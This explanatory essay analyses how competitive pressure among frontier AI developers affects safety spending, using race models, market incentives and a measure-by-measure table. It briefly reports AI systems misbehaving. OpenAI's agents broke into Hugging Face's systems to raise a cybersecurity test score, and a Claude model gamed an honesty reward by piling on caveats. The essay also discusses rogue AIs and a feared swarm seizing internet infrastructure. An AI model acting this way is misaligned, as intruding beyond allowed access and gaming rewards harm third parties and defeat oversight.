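# Competitive pressure and layered safety measures in frontier AI development

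## What is meant by competitive pressure, and by holistic safety measures?

An AI company is under competitive pressure when it can expect to lose customers, investment, staff or some of its lead if it moves more slowly than its rivals. Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk holds that this pressure makes companies spend too little on safety. It tends to recommend several remedies at once, from technical safeguards in the models to law and international agreement, and "holistic" is a loose word for the combination. The word also implies that the measures work better together than each does alone, which requires separate evidence from showing that any one of them works.

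### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) listed senior signers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and those four are a reasonable list of the leading Western developers at the end of 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, reproduces an index of safety practices that also covers xAI and two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

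According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives these figures in a passage about the company's decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and he has some reason to make that delay look like a large sacrifice. StanislavKrym (2026) copied the passage to the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a critic who wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic's, agrees that the American lead over China is short and puts it nowhere near the many years that such a slowdown would take.

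Caution is harder for a company to justify when its lead over its competitors is small. Six extra weeks of testing would use up about half of a three-month lead but little of a one-year lead.

AI companies also compete for money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and moved to a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so investors can react to a slowdown within hours. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's essay announcing the six-week delay, rather than falling as the theory of competitive pressure would suggest, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors reward, and the shares had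 dipped below their $83 offering price only the week before.

Safety investment means the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer spends on reducing the chance of harm, beyond what it needs to sell its product. A company already has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, because insulted customers leave, but it has weaker reasons to protect people who will never buy from it. Economists call harm to those people an externality, meaning a cost that one party's actions impose on others and that the party therefore does not take into account.

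A 2026 incident shows the pattern on a small scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident also affected OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said it forced the company to pause its own model training. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei judged the economic damage minimal but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would fall on people with no stake in the developer.

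When several companies leave the same harm out of their decisions and watch one another, a race to the bottom can follow, in which each lowers its safety standard because others have done so or may do so. This can happen even if no company wants less safety. In a fictional story from the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, a company's chief risk officer warns that the next model could make it much easier to hack into critical systems. Another executive replies that competitors have done much less, so whatever the company does already goes above and beyond. The executive is judging the company's safety measures against its rivals' and ignoring the danger itself.

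Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" but hopes for a race to the top, in which one company's higher standard leads others to match it. As evidence, he says that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim and is relying on memory, though his account is fairly specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but objects that Anthropic races for capability in order to lead on safety, and so draws the other companies into both races.

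### Four branches of safety work

"Safety" covers many different kinds of work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning (ML), divides safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. A self-driving car, for example, has to obey a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden behind a branch, but ignore one on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and a mistake in any one can kill. Hostile inputs are harder to handle because an attacker looks for the cases that the designers missed.

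Monitoring means watching what models do and can do, in testing and in use, to detect faults and dangerous abilities. It includes learning when to trust a model. If a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. An operator who knows that the percentages are accurate can judge when to overrule the model. Monitoring also includes looking for abilities that nobody planned. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although they had never explicitly trained it to.

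Alignment is the work of giving a system goals that match what people want. In a standard cautionary tale, a governor of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, so citizens bred cobras, killed them and collected the money. The bounty rewarded a measurable proxy for the real aim, and people exploited the difference once they had a reason to. The same thing happens in training. An AI system playing a boat-racing game got a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

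Systemic safety concerns a model's surroundings, meaning the institutions, incentives, security and decision-making around it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of nuclear weapons, which were dependable as devices, yet misunderstanding and political turmoil led to several close calls during the Cold War. Because they were writing mainly for engineers, they limited their own agenda to using machine learning to improve cyberdefence and leaders' decisions. The wider sense is more useful here because it includes competition between AI companies.

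No branch of safety work can replace another. A system with well-chosen goals may still pursue the wrong ones in a situation unlike anything in its training, or it may run on software that an attacker has taken over, and somebody has to watch for both. The resulting strategy, which engineers call defence in depth, uses several different protections in a row so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes sit in different places, so that each slice covers gaps in the next. The protections can still fail together if a single cause weakens all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A commercial deadline that shortens all the safety work could easily be such a cause.

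The 2021 agenda already discussed competition. Its example is Boeing, which kept pace with its competitors by accepting unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX and pressuring inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that neither economic incentives nor regulation would be enough to produce safe models, partly because lobbyists and the fear of falling behind other countries can put pressure on regulators too. They proposed starting safety research early, while basic design choices are still open.

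### Four sources of catastrophic risk

Two years later, the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues extended the discussion from research problems to companies and states. It groups catastrophic risks by source and proposes remedies for each.

| Source of risk | How the harm comes about | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI on purpose to do large-scale harm, for instance to create a pathogen | Biosecurity, limits on access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
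| AI race | Companies or states deploy unsafe systems, or hand control to them, to keep up with rivals | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaks and thefts happen in complex organisations with a weak safety culture | Internal and external audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems that pursue aims of their own | Technical research on control, no deployment in high-risk settings before a demonstration of safety |

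The case for a broad response rests on links between the risks in the table. A race could lead a company to spend less on information security, and one of its models could then leak and reach someone who wants to do harm with it. A hurried research team with poor safety habits could mistake work on general capability for safety work. Its models would then improve faster, leaving less time to learn how to control them and giving rivals a new reason to hurry. Military competition could push states towards more potent and more autonomous weapons, which would make any later loss of control deadlier. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that "targeted" work, such as technical research on control, should no longer be pursued alone, but alongside "broad" measures on companies, law and international relations.

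The overview presents these chains as thought experiments. They show that the risks could feed one another, but not how often or how strongly they do. Competition is at or near the start of all three chains, so it is a little odd to list the race as one of four sources of risk. Grey and Segerie instead treat misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic effects as the causes of harm, and race dynamics and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of harm more likely and more severe. The overview's own examples fit this view better. If the race were a separate source, a company could in principle deal with the other three sources and leave the race alone. But an amplifier also weakens the work on those three, so easing the race would help with all of them.

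### Lowering the risk and lowering the pressure

Some safety measures lower the risk of harm without changing the competitive pressure on developers, while others change the pressure itself. Red teaming, in which people play the attacker to find a model's faults, lowers the risk, as does better security for the files that contain a model. Neither changes what a company stands to lose by moving slowly, and because both take time and money, a company in a tight race has a reason to do less of them. A rule that binds every competing developer reduces that loss directly, because a company doesn't fall behind when its rivals have to wait too. In arguing for regulation, Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies will be more willing to develop a safety measure if they cannot sell their products without it, especially if their rivals face the same requirement.

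Which effect a measure has depends on whom it binds as well as on what it requires. The overview suggests that at least 30 percent of a laboratory's research scientists should work on safety. A company that did this alone would be moving people off the work that keeps it level with its rivals, while a law requiring it of every company would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. Similarly, Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors, but his company, Anthropic, has adopted only 14 days for itself, as Parekh points out. A difference of that size would be expected if adopting a measure before rivals do puts a company at a disadvantage. The evidence is weak, though, because the shorter period is an experiment, as Lifland notes, and a company may start small for other reasons.

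Amodei's September essay divides its proposals in nearly the same way. Anthropic could commit on its own to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and processes. Pacing, which means limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can keep up with, requires other companies and governments to take part. According to Amodei, only coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The employees who signed the July statement likewise addressed it to the US government.

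A common rule relieves only the pressure from the companies it covers. An American law would not bind Chinese developers who are 6 to 12 months behind, which is one reason Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary. The risk would also remain if all competition ended. The 2023 overview illustrates this with Chernobyl, a state-run plant with no competitor to beat, and the Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk, which also had none and accidentally released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people. Measures that reduce competitive pressure therefore cannot replace ordinary accident prevention.

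Technical research can both reduce risk directly and ease competitive pressure. A new method for finding hidden faults in a model lowers the risk for whoever uses it. If the method is also cheap and quick, a careful company gives up less by using it, so there is less pressure to skip it. Hendrycks and colleagues expressed this hope in their 2021 agenda, writing that early safety research "could help reduce the cost of building safe systems" and with it the pressure to take shortcuts. Such research does much less for protections that mainly require time, such as a long trial before release, because delay is a serious disadvantage when competitors are only a few months apart.

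## Why would a company that fears a catastrophe still spend too little on preventing it?

Spending too little on preventing a catastrophe is harder to explain in a company whose leaders fear one and expect to suffer from it themselves than in a company that thinks one impossible. The usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It requires only a prize for finishing first and a danger that reaches every company, whichever of them causes it, so it applies even if nobody in the company is greedy or foolish.

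### Two companies and one table

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very capable AI system, and each must choose between careful and hasty development. The company that finishes first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both choose the same way, each has an even chance of finishing first, but if only one is hasty, it always finishes first. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a hasty winner causes one 20% of the time. A disaster destroys the prize, and each company loses 50. The numbers are illustrative.

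| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | Company 50, rival 50 | Company −10, rival 70 |
| **Company is hasty** | Company 70, rival −10 | Company 30, rival 30 |

A hasty company with a careful rival has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 50, so it expects to gain 70. If both are hasty, each has a 40% chance of gaining 100 and still has a 20% chance of losing 50, so each expects to gain 30. A careful company with a hasty rival never wins but still faces the 20% risk its rival creates, so it expects to lose 10.

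In both columns, a company expects more from being hasty than from being careful. It expects 70 rather than 50 if its rival is careful, and 30 rather than −10 if its rival is hasty. Each company can work this out, so both are hasty and both expect 30, although both would prefer the 50 they could expect if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

These figures already include the companies' fear of disaster, since each company counts a disaster as a loss of 50. That fear has little effect because a company with a hasty rival faces the same 20% risk whether or not it is careful, so being careful would only lose it the prize.

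The table leaves out harm to outsiders. If a disaster also caused a loss of 10,000 to the rest of the world, two rushing companies would impose an expected loss of 2,000 on people who had no say, and neither company's figures would change. So the companies can end up with less safety than they want, and even what they want may be less than the public needs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes a related distinction for the companies alone, between the contest for the prize and the externality that each company's speed imposes on the others.

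### Changing one number

The argument holds only if four conditions are met. Finishing first has to be worth much more than finishing second, and taking care has to slow a company down. A disaster has to hurt the careful company even when its rival causes it. Finally, the companies must be unable to make promises that their rivals can rely on.

Haste is not always the better choice if the chance of disaster from a hasty winner is 40% instead of 20%. A hasty company with a careful rival then expects 40, less than the 50 it would get by being careful too. Against a hasty rival, haste is still better, at 10 against −20. Each company does best by matching the other, so mutual care and mutual haste are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone.

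*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the real race probably has this second structure. In the essay's version, the cautious option is to build nothing, which leaves everyone where they are. If winning is worth W and losing control of the AI costs D, nobody gains by breaking a mutual pause once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. By their estimates, a mutual pause could be stable.

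The weak point is the ratio of nine to one. A commenter on the essay objected that decision-makers may value winning enormously, because a well-behaved superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. For a leader who values winning that much, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is much higher.

Even in a stag hunt, companies need to trust each other. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume that a company will cooperate if it expects more from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other side is to cooperate. With a 40% chance of disaster in the example above, a company should be careful only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be. With the original 20% chance, it should expect more from defecting even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

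Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the results in the table. Cooperation becomes easier if mutual care yields more than 50, if a lone careful company loses less than 10, if a lone hasty company gains less than 70, or if mutual haste yields less than 30. Most remedies for competitive pressure are meant to change one of these numbers.

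### How much safety the winner keeps

Treating safety as a choice between "careful" and "hasty" is crude, because real companies decide how much to spend on it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes what happens when each team can choose any level of safety, and later researchers have often built on its model.

In a model of the race, each of n teams has a capability c that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team can gain a lot by skipping precautions when μ is small, whereas capability mostly decides the race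 when μ is large.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each has a reason to cut safety. Lowering safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to the team, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Further cuts stop being worthwhile at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

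The race therefore ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, when each could have had 0.5 if both had stayed at complete safety. The teams fall into the same trap as in the two-company table, but through small steps that each look sensible.

The general formula for teams without information is

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en),

with no risk at all once μ is at least en. Five teams instead of two raise the risk in this example from 50% to 80%, because each team now wins less often and so gives less weight to the danger of its own victory. Halving enmity brings the risk down to 60% with five teams, and to zero with two.

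Information about capabilities increases the risk of catastrophe, which is the model's least obvious result. The risks below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

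In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that compare their models on public leaderboards and are only a few months apart know much more about one another. If the 2013 model is right that complete ignorance is the safest case, the industry has moved away from it.

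That is a poor argument for secrecy, though. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need. Even if learning how capable a rival is makes a company race harder, learning how careful the rival is may reassure it. The model does not treat information about a rival's caution separately, and this is the information that companies in a stag hunt lack.

The percentages aren't forecasts, and adding teams can either raise or lower the risk. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Lowering enmity has a more dependable effect, reducing the risk or leaving it at zero in every version of the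 model.

Much of the enmity between companies is financial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every company values those causes as highly as its own profits, a pledge of half the winnings halves the effective enmity. With two teams, public capabilities, μ = 1 and e = 1, this lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. The effect weakens as the companies care less about the causes and disappears if they regard the donations as worthless.

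### Racing at a loss

A company has a limited supply of chips and researchers, so whatever it uses for one purpose is unavailable for another. Armstrong and colleagues take a team's capability as given, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Resources used for speed raise a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while resources used for safety lower the chance of catastrophe but delay AGI's arrival.

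If more companies divide up the same total resources, each company puts a larger share of what it has into speed. The industry then moves faster and spends less on safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

In the model, a company can also expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but the companies still race. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains why: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

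In the two-company table, a company convinced that its rival will race is still better off racing too, even if a hasty winner causes a disaster 70% of the time. Even a company certain to win hastily would then expect to lose 5, and two hasty companies would each expect to lose 20. But a careful company with a hasty rival would expect to lose 35, because it would face the same danger with no chance of the prize.

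*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a model of when companies choose to invest. In the model, every company bears the cost of a catastrophe whatever it does, so that cost doesn't deter any of them, however large it is. Greater potential damage even widens the range of conditions under which companies deploy at an expected loss, which the paper calls the "suicide region".

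This seems to contradict the stag hunt, in which a higher chance of disaster makes restraint stable. The two cases differ in what a company believes about its rivals. If a rival will go ahead regardless, the danger is the same whatever the company does, so it cancels out. If the rival will hold back as long as the company does, the company's own haste creates the danger, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh allow for such conditional behaviour in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two companies can speed up or pause at any moment. Fear of catastrophe can therefore slow a race when companies have good reason to expect restraint from one another.

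Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four kinds of policy can help in some circumstances, but none helps in all. Consolidation is the most direct, because having fewer companies reduces the pressure to put everything into speed. But it also has costs outside the trade-off between speed and safety, since each remaining company would have more power over a very important technology.

Limits on resources such as computing power can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on the number of companies. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of companies they can also make the outcome safer once AGI arrives, because companies under less competitive pressure spend part of them on safety. A cap on chips could therefore do harm when there are few companies and help when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting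 those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and AGI development.

The economists also find that commitment devices, which bind a company firmly enough that rivals believe its promises, can help. If one company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private companies. Both findings depend on the promise being believable, and a company under pressure has strong reason to make promises it may later abandon.

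The model could also explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building it. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a common rule frees them all from pressure that none can escape alone. The requests could still be sincere, since a company in the position shown in the table would want such a rule.

### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

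In these models, a company never gains by letting a rival go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds a reason to wait, since a company can learn from what happens to its rival.

Two companies each have a finished system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or later. Immediate release reveals whether the system is safe. A company that waits can test its system privately, though the test may miss a fault. Whoever releases a safe system first keeps a larger share of the market. The two systems tend to share faults, because developers build them in similar ways.

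Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its company 1 in liability. Immediate release therefore loses 0.10 on average in the first period. If private testing is perfect, two companies acting together would wait, because they could learn as much from the test as from a release, at no cost.

Suppose the first company to release keeps 80% of the market instead of half. If the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, there is a 45% chance that both are safe and will later compete. A company that goes first then gains 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135, which is more than the 0.10 it loses. Each company does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both release untested systems that they would have held back if they had decided together.

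If the systems' faults are independent, the advantage of going first falls to about 0.06, and no company would accept a loss of 0.10 for that. But if both release, they split the market and the loss, so each loses only 0.05, which the 0.06 advantage outweighs. Each company will wait if the other waits and release if the other releases. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

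Similar systems make the race more likely, even though a company might be expected to take more care when its rival's faults are probably its own. If one company's system is safe, its rival's almost certainly is too, and a head start is most valuable when both systems are safe.

When tests are poor, competition can instead delay release. Suppose the systems are alike and have a 60% chance of being unsafe, testing catches three in four unsafe systems, and going first secures only 60% of the market. Together the companies would earn about 0.20 if at least one released now, and about 0.14 if both waited. But neither goes first, because the first company would bear the expected loss while its rival learned the result without taking that risk.

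This second finding is no reassurance about the worst risks, because Choi and colleagues assume that a company can end the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. If a rival's release causes a catastrophe that cannot be undone, a company learns nothing useful from it. The delay also counts as "insufficient entry" only when measured against the companies' joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society would be large, the public is usually better off when both companies wait. Learning from a rival's mistakes could plausibly reduce ordinary product failures, where the damage is limited and visible.

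The two distortions need remedies other than more liability. The right level of liability can align the companies' joint interest with the public's, but each company would still want to get ahead of the other. Removing that motive would require shrinking the advantage of going first or making the systems less alike, and Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have good tools for either. They see a case for direct rules based on the risk of each system, as in the European Union's AI Act.

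### Why other industries do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't normally sell dangerous medicines. Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, take this as a serious challenge to the theory. They think the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators have made it expensive for companies to sell unsafe products.

Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, or pay less for them, and a company with a bad record loses its reputation. Liability law makes the company pay for injuries. Regulators can forbid a product or fine its maker. In the original two-company table, a penalty of 45 for haste would make care the better choice whether the rival is careful or hasty. A hasty company would expect 25 instead of 70 against a careful rival, and −15 instead of 30 against a hasty one. The companies would still compete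 as hard as before on everything else.

Each of these supports depends on conditions that advanced AI may not meet. Customers need to know how safe a product is, but they can't inspect a neural network, and even its developers find its decisions hard to explain. Waiting for accidents to reveal faults works badly when a single accident could be catastrophic. A company that overestimates how safe its system is will spend too little on safety, even with excellent incentives.

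Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. The people put at risk by facial recognition may have no dealings with the seller, which is partly why Microsoft asked for regulation.

Courts can in principle make a company pay for such harm, but they can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. A company that would go bankrupt at a loss of 50 has no financial reason to treat a loss of 50,000 as worse. Regulators could act before the harm occurs, but they often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. If AI improves in sudden leaps, both the courts and the market may respond too late.

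The comparison with medicines therefore shows that competition leads to unsafe products only where the penalties for them are weak. AI companies face much the same penalties as other companies for harms that are common, visible and small enough for a company to pay for. The theory is strongest for rare, very large harms, which are the main subject of this literature.

Askell and colleagues add two reasons to think their own analysis is too gloomy. First, it assumes that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that describing companies this way can help make it true. Second, the analysis mostly considers a single round of choices. Companies that interact repeatedly can reward care and punish haste, which usually makes cooperation easier. The second reason is weaker if AI progress is so fast that one round decides everything.

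### A race without a finish line

All of this assumes a large reward for being first, and some critics doubt there is one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI competition has none. They write mainly about the United States and China, but most of their evidence concerns companies.

They argue that knowledge about AI spreads too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Rivals can also train their models on the answers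 a leader's models give. Anthropic has reported campaigns by three Chinese companies to do this, involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Customers also switch easily between models based on cost and convenience.

If this is right, the company that finishes second loses much less than the models assume. Suppose second place in the original table is worth 60 instead of nothing, provided no disaster occurs. Two careful companies would then expect 80 each, while a hasty company with a careful rival would still expect 70, so neither careful company would gain by becoming hasty. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a team's own success, enmity would fall from about 0.67 to about 0.27.

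Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those depend on factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. The exception that matters most for AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A company with better internal models could then improve faster than its rivals and turn a short lead into a long one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because returns usually diminish and electricity and hardware would become the limits. But Choi and colleagues include this feedback among their reasons to expect the leader to have an advantage, along with data from users and the difficulty of switching once an AI agent has learned a customer's habits.

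Companies act on the prize they expect, so they would hurry just as much if they wrongly believed the race had a finish line as if it really had one. Askell and colleagues point out that even in a race that never ends, a company may hurry just to stay ahead, especially if its rivals are close behind. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that treating AI as a race undermines safety. Their argument is better evidence that racing is unwise than that companies feel no pressure to race.

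When knowledge spreads fast, second place becomes more valuable, but the leader's margin stays small. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, which falls as second place becomes more valuable. If the spread of knowledge halves both the lead and enmity, safety doesn't improve. DeepSeek took four months to answer o1, which could mean that being first is worth less than companies think, but it also shows how little time a leader has for extra testing before a rival catches up.

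## Which safety measures does the market reward, and which does it neglect?

A developer that is only a few months ahead can't take every precaution it would like. Competition affects some precautions more than others. Some safety work helps sell the product, so a company in a race has good reason to do it.

In an online exchange with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, a reader objected that competition often makes products safer, since makers of cars and baby products advertise safety and customers pay more for it. Dafoe replied that safety and competitive performance are hard to separate. He suggested treating "safety" as a residual, meaning whatever safety is left after counting everything that improves performance. A delivery company wants vans with good brakes because a crashed van can't make deliveries, so good brakes count as performance. A softer bonnet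 that protects pedestrians doesn't help the van make deliveries, so it belongs to the residual.

The definition excludes any safety measure that competition rewards, so it shows nothing until someone specifies which measures remain. That list can change, because a precaution drops off it as soon as customers start to demand it.

The reader thought that competition degrades AI safety only because of externalities, and that the problem would be small if AI endangered only its developers and their customers. Dafoe disagreed, because someone in a close contest may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up. Customers also sometimes don't want to pay for safety, which neither view easily explains. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers took them, although they could see the belts and would have been the ones to benefit.

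### The safety tax

A "safety tax" is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer, compared with the same system without the precaution.

Suppose a company earns 1,000 a year from a model and adds a filter against dangerous requests. Running the filter costs 10, and the company loses another 5 because the filter sometimes refuses customers' harmless requests. The tax is 15, or 1.5% of revenue. If some banks then sign up because they trust the filtered model more, bringing in 40 of profit, the tax becomes −25, and the company is better off with the filter. If the filter protects only people who aren't customers, it brings in no new business and the tax stays at 15.

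Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Discarding that much frontier training is expensive, but customers also dislike needless disclaimers, so Anthropic may well have gained from the decision, which would make it a negative tax. The company gives no figures that would settle this.

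The loss from a delay is harder to estimate because it depends on how close the race is. Dafoe describes competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a company's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more in winning and its rivals change nothing. The slope is flat for a company that is far ahead or far behind, and steep when the competitors are level. If the prize is worth 100, six weeks of extra testing reduce a company's expected winnings by 3 when each week lowers its chance of winning by half a percentage point, and by 30 when each week lowers it by five points. A company could therefore keep the same precaution for years and then drop it when a rival catches up.

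### Measure by measure

A precaution is most likely to be weakened or skipped under a deadline when it takes time, protects people outside the company and makes no difference that a buyer would notice. The ratings in the last column of this table are based on that reasoning rather than on measurements.

| Measure | Main costs | Who gains | Can a buyer see it? | Exposure to a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
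| Robustness in ordinary use | Staff, computing power for training | Customers and the company | Yes, every day | Low |
| Robustness against attackers | Computing power on each request, refused requests | Mostly the possible victims of misuse | Barely, though refusals are obvious | High |
| Monitoring of a company's own tests and internal use | Computing power, staff to check alarms | Outsiders, and the company if it avoids a scandal | No | High |
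| Alignment research | Staff, discarded or postponed training | Customers for common faults, everybody for rare ones | Only the common faults | Low for visible faults, high for hidden ones |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Delay before release, staff | Mostly the public | Only what the company publishes | High |
| Protection of model weights | Staff, slower internal work | The company first, then the public | No, but the company wants it anyway | Low, up to what the weights are worth to the company |

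*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. That claim is too sweeping for ordinary robustness, because customers soon complain when a company neglects it, but it fits the high-exposure rows much better.

Customers see the drawbacks of making a model resist attackers more easily than the benefits. They notice when it refuses a harmless question about chemistry, but not when it refuses somebody else's question about nerve gas. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude 4 You*, the company said these measures should not cause refusals "except on a very narrow set of topics". This assurance suggests that Anthropic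 expected broad refusals to lose it business.

The trade-off is even clearer in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Anthropic reduces the cyber safeguards for outside testers and some early-access partners, who need the model's full ability for testing and defensive work. The safeguards evidently make the model less useful to these users, or Anthropic would have no reason to reduce them.

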